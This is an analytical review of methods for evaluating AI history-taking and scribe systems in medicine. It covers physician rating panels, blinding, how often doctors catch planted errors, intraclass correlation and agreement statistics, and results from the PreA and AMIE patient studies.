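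Ratings can also show what psychologists call a halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves a rater's view of everything else. A physician who admires the system's fluent account of the present illness may rate the past history more leniently. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent language makes doctors more trusting, but found no study that tested this directly.

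Some evidence suggests that raters can distinguish style from content when they score the two separately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals rated replies to patients' messages. They scored GPT-3.5's replies higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, but the scores for relevance and accuracy did not differ significantly. Yu and colleagues collected one overall score for each part of the history, so readers cannot tell how much of a 4.48 reflects the writing and how much the content.

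The physicians may also have rated too generously, since a rater who will never treat the patient has little reason to be strict. The paper gives no way to check this. A simple control would be to include some histories with an important fact removed. If those also averaged 4.5, the scores would be useless for detecting that kind of omission.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with doctors' own histories. The same raters might have given those a 4.1 or a 4.9, so we can't tell whether the system's 4.48 for the present illness is impressive or disappointing. Yu and colleagues had a human-written history for each of the 40 cases, because the simulated patient's answers came from one. They could have mixed those histories in with the system's and asked the physicians to rate both without knowing which was which. Studies of PreA and AMIE, two other history-taking systems, did include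 blinded comparisons.

A study of AI scribes at the Veterans Health Administration compared them with a human baseline. The researchers recorded five standardised primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. Without the clinicians' notes, the researchers could have ranked the 11 products but not learned that, on average, they scored lower than clinicians.

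That result doesn't mean that Yu and colleagues' histories are worse than a doctor's. A scribe has to follow other people's conversation, and NEJM Clinician reports that some of the recordings included accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks. A pre-consultation system asks its own questions and receives typed answers.

Blinding is rarely perfect, because AI text often has a recognisable style. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, raters correctly identified 73% of the AI replies and 50% of the doctors'. With equal numbers of each, that is about 62% correct, against 50% for guessing, so the blinding was only partly successful.

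Doctors' notes are also an imperfect benchmark. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. One type of error was recording a tentative diagnosis as definite, as when a doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion". The standard was strict, since a good note can leave things out on purpose. Still, a system could match doctors in a blind rating and make many mistakes.

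### How many planted errors do doctors catch?

Researchers can measure how well doctors check AI text by planting errors in it. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

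*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, so the average physician missed at least 2.6. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Doctors can evidently approve of a text that contains serious errors.

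The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Something similar could happen to a physician who reads 20 competent histories in a row. The comparison isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues' physicians were grading rather than working through an inbox, which may have made them more critical. But they had only a quarter of the conversation to check a history against, while the physicians in the simulation were looking for mistakes in a reply to a message.

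Fox and colleagues summarise what appears to be the same experiment and report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Doctors therefore don't seem to be worse at noticing missing information than at noticing errors, at least when the clues are available to them.

Giving reviewers the source helps, but they still miss many omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the full documents and highlight important sentences that the summaries had left out. In the 38 reviews without software assistance, the clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and spent about 11 minutes on each document. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%.

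GPT-5 wrote the list of omissions in that study, and only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on it. The 50.4% therefore partly measures disagreement between GPT-5 and the clinicians about what was important. The three clinicians were also co-authors, and with so few people the average could easily be different for another group.

Experience only partly protects physicians against wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

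General training in AI doesn't fully solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

### Panels and instruments in other studies

Eighteen physicians is a large panel for this field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged the output of language models. Forty-seven of the studies used five raters or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty.

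Five-point rating scales were the most common, appearing in 24 studies. Only two studies relied on a validated (previously tested) questionnaire alone, and two on a checklist, though some others combined several methods. Five studies didn't define the qualities their raters were supposed to judge. Twelve assessed whether the output could cause harm. The reviewers also found that raters in some studies struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart or interpreted the same criterion differently. Yu and colleagues' method is therefore fairly typical, apart from its unusually large panel.

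*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* proposes a standard procedure called QUEST, developed from an earlier review. Researchers who use it first define the model's task and who will be affected, then run the ratings and resolve disagreements. *Four general‐purpose large language models*, a study of answers about knee replacement, used an adapted version. Three surgeons agreed on the criteria beforehand and rated 80 answers on 13 qualities, including accuracy, clarity and harm, without knowing which model had written each answer.

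The best-known instrument for rating medical notes is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine qualities: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* describes it as validated for progress notes and discharge summaries, which differ from a history that software collects before a visit.

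*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* defines an accurate note as "free of incorrect information" and a thorough one as documenting all the issues of importance to the patient. Raters can't judge either quality without knowing what the patient said or could have said. The study dropped the "up-to-date" item because its raters didn't have the patient's other recent notes. By the same logic, physicians who are given five dialogue turns could use PDQI-9 to judge whether a history is organised, comprehensible, succinct and internally consistent, but they should leave accuracy and thoroughness blank.

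*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* describes a better arrangement. Raters had the recording and transcript of each visit and compared an AI note with a specialist's note, with the two labelled "Model 1" and "Model 2".

PDQI-9 wasn't designed to check whether a note contains specific items, and *Beyond Time Saved* cites an emergency medicine study in which it didn't adequately distinguish better scribe notes from worse ones. QNOTE, another validated instrument, fits pre-consultation histories more closely because it covers each section of a note separately. In *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality*, raters used it to judge whether the chief complaint gave enough information to direct the history of present illness, and whether that history was sufficient, concise, clear and well organised.

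A checklist is the simplest way to find gaps. The researchers who dropped the "up-to-date" item added 18 elements of their own, such as the reason for the visit and a medication list. For Yu and colleagues' system, a checklist could ask whether each history mentions allergies and whether the dialogue and the record support what it reports. The neck-pain history would lose marks for vaccinations and transfusions, and a hospital could decide whether those marks matter.

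Counting errors gives a more concrete result than an average score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. They found that 1.47% contained invented information and that 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or management. That is about 84 potentially harmful sentences, and a developer can examine each one.

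Specialists can produce meaningful error counts. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They recorded 0.1 errors per reading in reports with none planted, 1.3 in those with one or two, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. But they judged 71% of the invented findings to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. Raters should therefore also record how severe each error is.

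Error counts also depend heavily on the rules for counting. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes, using AI models to verify errors, and found a failure in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard. Two counts are comparable only if both teams defined an error the same way and gave reviewers the same evidence.

### What do expert readers notice?

Doctors' ratings are still worth having despite these problems. The usual cheap alternative is to count the words that a new history shares with the original record, which can give a dangerous mistake a high score and a harmless change a low one. A doctor would see immediately that "the patient has no drug allergies" and "the patient has drug allergies" mean opposite things, though they differ by one word, and that "short of breath" and "dyspnoea" mean the same, though they share none.

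Experts also notice faults that developers did not think to list. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, specialists reviewed simulated history-taking in Malay. They objected that some patients described all their symptoms at once, located their pain in anatomical terms or used formal medical vocabulary. They suggested the familiar phrase "ubat kencing manis" for diabetes medicine and caught incorrect drug names.

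A clinician can also recognise an unsupported diagnosis. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested what happens when AI notes mention a possible diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. Later AI summaries sometimes repeated it, and standard metrics did not detect this. A clinician on the research team, who didn't know which summaries came from the altered records, agreed with the study's evaluator in 22 of 24 pairs on whether the error had spread. In a pre-consultation history, such a suggestion could influence the doctor before they see the patient.

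AI judges aren't a ready substitute, because the difficulty with missing information that DeLucia and colleagues found also arises when AI judges check notes. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using a language model to check notes against transcripts. The chance that the model scored a flawed note below the correct version was 79% to 94% when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Human raters could follow the same procedure.

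Yu and colleagues' physicians were well placed to judge whether a history was relevant, sensible and pleasant to read, and their scores are decent evidence that it usually was. The reasons for those scores would have been more useful to a developer than the scores themselves. In the neck-pain case, two physicians took a point off the chief complaint and three took one off the present illness, but the paper doesn't report what they wanted changed.

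## How far do the physicians agree, and how many ratings are enough?

Yu and colleagues report average ratings with standard deviations of 0.22 for the chief complaint, 0.13 for the history of present illness and 0.10 for the past history. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Yu's team takes these low figures as evidence of "consistent agreement among raters", but the physicians could give only whole numbers, and whole numbers that average 4.56 can't be that close together.

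### The smallest possible spread

If all the physicians had given the same score, the average would be a whole number. An average of 4.56 needs a mixture, and the tightest one is 56% fives and 44% fours. Its standard deviation is

√(0.56 × 0.44) = 0.50

No other mixture of whole numbers has a smaller spread. For any whole number x, the product (x − 4)(x − 5) is zero or positive. Averaging this product over all the ratings, whose mean is m, and rearranging gives

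variance ≥ (m − 4)(5 − m)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The minimum is also 0.50 for the present illness and 0.46 for the past history. These minimums are two to five times the reported figures.

Real ratings usually vary by more than the minimum. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants for primary care patients, clinicians rated how realistic the simulated patients' records were. They gave the top score 97% of the time and the average was 4.91, yet the standard deviation was 0.55. The remaining 3% must have averaged about 2, and these few low scores widened the spread.

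Anyone can run this kind of check on a published table. BayesFactor's *How to check Likert scale summaries for plausibility* (2016) outlines code for testing whether a mean and standard deviation are possible on a given rating scale. A standard deviation can also be too large for the reported mean. *The data are on a 1-5 scale, the mean is 4.61* (2024) discusses a reported standard deviation of 1.64, although the maximum possible with that scale and mean is 1.19.

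### What the reported figures probably describe

Yu and colleagues' figures must describe averages of some kind, because averages vary less than single ratings. If single ratings vary independently with standard deviation s, the average of n ratings has standard deviation s/√n. Each physician rated 20 cases and each case had nine raters, so the researchers could have averaged the scores by physician or by case. The last two columns show how much those averages would vary by chance alone if single ratings had the smallest possible spread.

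| Part of the history | Reported | Minimum for single ratings | Chance variation, averages by physician | Chance variation, averages by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Present illness | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Past history | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The reported figures fit averages by physician best and fit averages by case badly, because two of them are smaller than chance alone would normally produce. The case averages could be that close together if some physicians gave nearly everything a 4 and others gave nearly everything a 5, but those two groups would not be agreeing with each other.

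Yu and colleagues may instead have calculated the spread of the nine ratings within each case and then averaged the 40 results, which would be real evidence of agreement. But if just one of the nine physicians differs from the rest by a point, the spread for that case is 0.31. For the present illness to average 0.13, all nine would have had to give identical scores in well over half of the cases. They didn't in the neck-pain case, the only one with published scores. The present illness received three fours and six fives (a spread of 0.47), and the chief complaint received two fours and seven fives (0.42).

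If the figures do describe physicians' averages, the 0.22 for the chief complaint is about twice what chance would produce. That would be evidence that some physicians are consistently stricter than others, though only modestly, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points in their underlying standards.

### Same averages, opposite opinions

Even identical averages don't show that physicians agree about particular histories. In this invented example, four doctors rate the same four histories.

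| History | Dr A | Dr B | Dr C | Dr D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Comparing only doctors' average ratings can give the wrong idea of which doctors agree. Doctors A and B have the same average but disagree about every history, while doctors C and D have averages a full point apart but agree on which histories are better.

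The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement about particular cases. Researchers first divide the variation in the ratings into parts, and then calculate the share that comes from the cases:

ICC = σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_rater + σ²_residual)

The case variance reflects how much the histories differ in ways the raters agree on. The rater variance reflects how much the raters differ in leniency. The residual covers everything else, such as one physician's dislike of a particular history or a lapse of attention.

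For A and B, every history averages 4.5, so none of the variation comes from the cases and the ICC is zero. (The usual formulas give a negative estimate, which researchers normally treat as zero.) For C and D, the estimated variances are 0.33 for cases, 0.50 for raters and 0 for the residual, so the ICC is 0.33/0.83, or 0.40.

This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. If only the ranking of the histories matters, researchers can leave out the rater variance, which gives a "consistency" ICC of 1 for C and D. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different versions side by side. A consistency ICC clearly higher than the absolute one suggests that some raters are systematically stricter than others.

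### One physician or the average of nine?

Averaging several physicians' scores cancels out some of their differences. For an average of k raters, the formula becomes

ICC_k = σ²_case / (σ²_case + (σ²_rater + σ²_residual) / k)

Suppose the case variance is 0.10, the rater variance 0.01 and the residual variance 0.19. The ICC is then 0.33 for one physician's ratings, 0.60 for the average of three physicians' ratings and 0.82 for the average of nine. A panel of nine can rank the histories quite reliably even though two of its members often disagree.

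Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise choosing the version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that matches how people will use the measurement. In a clinic, one doctor will usually read each history, so the single-rater ICC is relevant for predicting whether that doctor will find it acceptable. The ICC for the average of nine raters is relevant to researchers who check an automatic evaluator against the panel's averages.

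Koo and Li describe an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. They recommend applying these labels to the confidence interval instead of the single estimate, and reporting which version of the ICC was used. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an ICC of 0.82 means that individual physicians agree well or that the researchers averaged the ratings of nine physicians who don't agree well.

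The standard advice needs adjusting for Yu and colleagues' design, because each physician rated only half of the cases. A history with more lenient raters would get a higher average rating than an equally good one with stricter raters. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain how to calculate an ICC for such incomplete designs. They warn against treating the data as if every physician had rated every case, or as if each case had a separate set of raters.

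Yu and colleagues don't report an ICC. They could calculate one from their existing data, because they have 360 ratings for each part of the history and the raters overlap between cases.

### When nearly every history scores well

The ICC can be low because the histories are similar in quality, even when the physicians rate carefully. In the example above, the rater and residual variances add up to 0.20. If the same physicians rated a mix of excellent and terrible histories, the case variance might be 1.00 and the ICC would be 1.00/1.20, or 0.83. If they rated only good histories, the case variance might be 0.03 and the ICC would be 0.03/0.23, or 0.13. The physicians' errors are the same size in both collections, but they make up most of the variation in the second. Kappa can fall for a similar reason when nearly all the answers are in one category.

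Yu and colleagues' histories may well be in this position, since their scores average around 4.5. Yu and colleagues could report the ICC alongside the full distribution of scores and the share of physician pairs who gave a history exactly the same score. The share of pairs within one point of each other would be much less useful. If every score were a 4 or a 5, all pairs would count as agreeing, even if the physicians had chosen at random. Exact agreement also needs to be compared with chance, since random choices in the proportions 56% and 44% would match about half the time.

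A better remedy is to add histories that ought to score badly. Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied cases and at least three raters for a study of reliability. Yu and colleagues have enough cases and raters, but their cases probably don't vary enough. They could have included histories from Phi4-14B's unfinished consultations, for example. If physicians gave those clearly lower scores, their high scores for the finished ones would be more convincing.

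*PatientAgentBench* used this approach on 75 conversations chosen to cover the whole scoring range, with extra cases at both extremes. Eight clinicians went through three rounds of practice, first scoring too generously and then overcorrecting. Even after this training, their scores were within one point of each other only 63% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating. For the quality of triage, the figure was 70%.

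### More raters or more cases?

Nine opinions on each history give a good estimate of what physicians think of that history. They can't show what physicians would think of the other 1,332. If N is the number of cases, R the number of physicians and k the number of ratings per case, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_case / N + σ²_rater / R + σ²_residual / (N × k)

Extra ratings of the same histories reduce only the last term. With the variances from the earlier example (0.10, 0.01 and 0.19), we can compare ways of using 18 physicians.

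| Design | Total ratings | Margin of error for the average | Possible rate of serious errors if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 9 ratings each | 360 | ±0.12 | up to 7.2% |
| 40 cases, 18 ratings each | 720 | ±0.11 | up to 7.2% |
| 180 cases, 2 ratings each | 360 | ±0.08 | up to 1.7% |
| 360 cases, 1 rating each | 360 | ±0.07 | up to 0.8% |

Doubling the number of ratings per case from 9 to 18 barely improves the margin of error. Spreading the original 360 ratings over 180 cases reduces it by about a third, with no extra work for the physicians. The exact margins depend on the invented variances, but only adding cases can reduce the error that comes from differences between cases.

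A margin of 0.12 is good enough for many purposes. If the true average for the present illness were 4.36 instead of 4.48, few hospitals would judge the system differently. The small number of cases matters much more for detecting rare, serious errors.

### Errors too rare to appear in 40 cases

Suppose the physicians had found no serious error in any of the 40 histories. If the true error rate were p, the chance of choosing 40 error-free histories at random would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. So even if the sample had no serious errors, about one history in 14 could still contain one, or about 99 of all 1,372 cases. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other designs.

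This assumes that the physicians would recognise every serious error. Having nine raters helps, because if each had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting an error, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them would. But adding more raters wouldn't reveal errors that can only be recognised from dialogue turns the raters weren't shown.

The researchers would also need to report the lowest scores, because averages can hide errors even when every rater notices them. Imagine that 4 of the 40 histories were dangerous, and that each of the nine physicians gave a 1 to every dangerous history they rated and a 5 to every other. If each physician happened to rate two of the dangerous ones, every physician's average would be 4.6, and the standard deviation between physicians would be zero. A table of these averages would look better than the real one for the chief complaint, even though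 one history in ten was dangerous.

There is no reason to think this happened in Yu and colleagues' study, but they could easily rule it out by publishing how many ones, twos and threes each part of the history received.

### How well do physicians agree in larger evaluations?

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing chatbots, gives a better idea of how much agreement to expect. Physicians judged whether chatbots' answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

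The physicians judged the criterion to be met 77% of the time. Two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians' agreement corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.4. They were answering a specific yes-or-no question, which should be easier to agree on than an overall score from 1 to 5.

Differences in leniency between physicians explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

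Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to inconsistent judgement in particular cases. This overstates the inconsistency, because their model has no term for real differences in quality between the chatbots' answers. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that about 59 of the 81.8 percentage points come from disagreement between physicians and 23 from differences they agreed on.

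Missing information seems to affect physicians' agreement more than medical uncertainty does. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Disagreement was also highest, at 30.0%, on criteria about seeking more context, which is close to what a history-taking system has to do. The physicians in Yu and colleagues' study did not have most of the dialogue, so very close agreement between them would be surprising. If they did agree, they may have given the system the benefit of the doubt.

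Agreement also depends on what the physicians are asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians with access to a reference answer independently assessed models' answers to the same 200 exam-style questions. When they judged whether the models' answers were correct, the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. They also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.208 for these ratings. Rating a history from 1 to 5 without a definition of each score may be more like rating difficulty than judging correctness.

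Clinicians also tend to agree only weakly when they score patient histories and messages. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes clinicians' ratings of clinical notes and replies to patients. Borgohain and Mariathas report an ICC of 0.43 for the average of two clinicians' ratings, adjusted for differences in leniency. This corresponds to roughly 0.27 for one clinician and 0.77 for an average of nine.

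Agreement can also depend on which system the physicians are judging. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), two independent groups of physicians each made 82,500 matching decisions about Chinese medical answers from 11 models. Agreement between the groups, measured as the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models. It fell below 0.6 on about 6% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters who agreed about an earlier system may therefore not agree about a new one. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians scored 0.672 against one another on the same measure on HealthBench.

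Published agreement figures need checking as well. Gourabathina and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 to 0.87 for the three physicians who judged each triage scenario, with the lowest agreement on text written by patients and on whether a patient could manage at home. But if the physicians' own votes set the reference standard, their 90.5% accuracy on the original scenarios implies that two physicians disagreed on about 19% of the yes-or-no questions on average, which would limit alpha to about 0.62 at most. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, or the researchers calculated them on different data.

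### Physicians with the same training

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their 18 physicians were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit, and that the narrow spread of ratings may reflect shared training or the habits of particular institutions. If so, the panel would be a poor guide to other doctors' opinions, however closely its members agreed.

Suppose the average strictness of physicians' ratings varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If all 18 physicians came from one hospital, that variation alone would add a margin of error of ±0.39 to the overall average. Recruiting another hundred physicians from the same hospital wouldn't reduce it. Recruiting three physicians from each of six hospitals would reduce it to ±0.16.

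None of the agreement statistics can detect an error that the whole panel shares, because they compare the physicians only with one another. If every physician is too lenient by half a point, or has learned not to ask about vaccinations, their ratings can still agree perfectly. The co-author who conducted the clinical evaluation works at a hospital affiliated with Sun Yat-sen University, but the paper doesn't say where the raters work or what their specialties are.

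Statistical guidance differs on which version of the ICC to use for such a panel. Koo and Li accept one that applies only to the raters in the study. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that this is seldom, if ever, appropriate, because researchers nearly always want to know what other raters would say. They recommend the version for randomly chosen raters even when the raters are a convenience sample, but warn that such a sample may not represent the wider profession. Their position makes more sense for pre-consultation, because doctors other than the 18 on the panel will read the histories.

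### A better use of 360 ratings

Yu and colleagues could have covered 300 cases with the same amount of reading. One physician would rate each of 270 histories, and three would rate each of the other 30, for a total of 360 ratings. The 30 shared histories would just meet Koo and Li's suggested minimum for estimating an ICC, provided they varied in quality.

If the physicians found no serious errors and would have recognised any, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. In practice, one physician will miss more than nine would, but even if each caught only a quarter of the serious errors, finding none would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 4%. With 40 cases, each read by nine independent physicians with the same catch rate, the limit would be about 8%.

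The physicians should come from several hospitals, and some should work in emergency medicine. They would also need to read the full dialogue for at least some cases. Because this takes longer, a hospital with a limited budget could have them do it only for the 30 shared cases and use their findings to estimate how many errors the quicker readings had missed.

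## What have studies with real patients measured?

Unlike the physicians who rated Yu and colleagues' histories, the doctors in the PreA trial had to treat the patients described to them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at two teaching hospitals in western China, one in Guilin and one in Gansu province. PreA is a chatbot that questions the patient by text or voice, then writes a report for the specialist with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

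### A shorter consultation

Between February and April 2025, researchers approached people in waiting rooms who were about to see one of 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. They randomly assigned 2,138 patients, or the relatives accompanying them, to three groups. One group used PreA alone, one used it with a staff member's help, and one saw the doctor as usual, without PreA. The analysis covers 2,069 people, about 690 in each group.

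The specialist read PreA's report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, so that nobody could paste it into the medical notes. In the control group, the specialist read a report that gave only the patient's age and sex.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | – |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
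| Doctors' rating of care coordination (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Tao and colleagues report a 28.7% cut in consultation time, measured from when the patient and doctor began talking. This excludes the time the doctor spent reading beforehand. With reading time included, the doctor spent 3.39 minutes on each PreA patient and 4.48 minutes on each control patient. That is a saving of 24%, which is still large for a doctor who sees more than 25 patients in a shift.

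Patients spent more time in total, since the chatbot and the consultation together took 6.65 minutes. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) describes the saving as partly a shift of effort from doctors to patients. The extra minutes may have mattered little to these patients, because they already waited over half an hour on average.

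Patients who had a staff member's help averaged 3.17 minutes with the doctor, a difference of 0.03 minutes from the unaided group. The margin of error is about 0.27 minutes, so help made little or no difference to the length of the visit. This result applies to people who could use a mobile phone and agreed to take part.

The specialists in the trial also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it (28.5 against 24.8). Doctors were not randomly assigned to take part, so the participants may already have been faster. Specialists saw an average of about 12 PreA patients each during the trial, which would save roughly 13 minutes in total. That is enough time for three or four more patients if a specialist saw all 12 in one shift, but not if they were spread over several.

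A doctor might finish a visit sooner because the history was ready, or because a plausible diagnosis in the report discouraged further questions. Visit length doesn't show which happened, and it isn't a health outcome. These visits were already very short, and Basu points out that the trial didn't measure repeat visits, adverse events, time to the correct diagnosis, or diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard.

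Tao and colleagues checked whether PreA changed what doctors wrote. They trained a program to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of control patients, and it did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments didn't differ significantly between the groups either. They take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting PreA's conclusions. The results are mildly reassuring on that point, but they also give no sign that PreA's reports improved anyone's decisions.

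### Useful compared with what?

For the care-coordination score, doctors rated how much the report helped them provide care. Unsurprisingly, a full history scored higher than a slip with the patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire might have scored nearly as well as PreA, but the trial didn't test one.

Tao and colleagues describe the rise from 1.73 to 3.69 as a 113% increase. Basu objects that the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the scores would be 0.73 and 2.69, and the increase would be 268%. The difference of about two points is the same on both scales. Doctors could also tell at a glance which patients had used PreA, and patients knew too, so enthusiasm for the chatbot may have raised both the doctors' and the patients' ratings.

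In a later comparison, experts rated PreA's histories 4.73 out of 5 and the specialists' notes 2.93. The comparison included cases in which the doctor had written nothing and left out cases in which PreA and the doctor disagreed, so the higher rating may not mean that PreA wrote better histories.

PreA's history agreed with the doctor's in 65.8% of the 576 cases. The two disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on whether history, diagnosis or tests were compared, so the doctor's history was blank in about 30%. If the experts gave every blank note the lowest score, the remaining notes must have averaged about 3.8, and missing notes would account for roughly half of the gap in scores.

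The blank notes matter because a hospital whose doctors often record no history could benefit from software that does. But they don't show whether PreA takes a better history than a doctor who writes one down. Leaving out the disagreements is harder to defend, since PreA was most likely to be wrong in those cases.

The trial also didn't test department triage, because every patient had already booked a specialist and was in the waiting room. Someone with a stiff neck who had mistakenly booked neurology would still have been in the wrong clinic, even with a good history. For a system like Yu and colleagues', the PreA trial is evidence only about history-taking.

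### A hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) followed its patients for longer. It tested AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, with people who had urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary.

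These patients were a selected group, and clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. They also had to have a single complaint, speak English as their main language and have a computer, because the study didn't allow phones. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older.

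Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished, a completion rate of 87.7%. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern.

In both of those cases, the complaint on the chart wasn't what the patient wanted to discuss. Two patients are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate a risk for department triage, because a system that relied on the booking note would have started from the wrong problem. None of the listed reasons was running out of rounds, which is how consultations fail in Yu and colleagues' simulations, and simulated patients never have trouble sharing a screen.

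Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list for the 98 patients who had attended.

| Position of the final diagnosis | Patients | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the list | 55 of 98 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% | 65% to 82% |
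| Anywhere in the list (up to seven) | 88 of 98 | 90% | 82% to 94% |

A doctor who reads the whole list can benefit from a correct suggestion in fifth place. Software that chose a clinic from the top diagnosis alone would rely on a correct diagnosis just over half the time, although a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right department. The raters also accepted suggestions that were very close but not exact.

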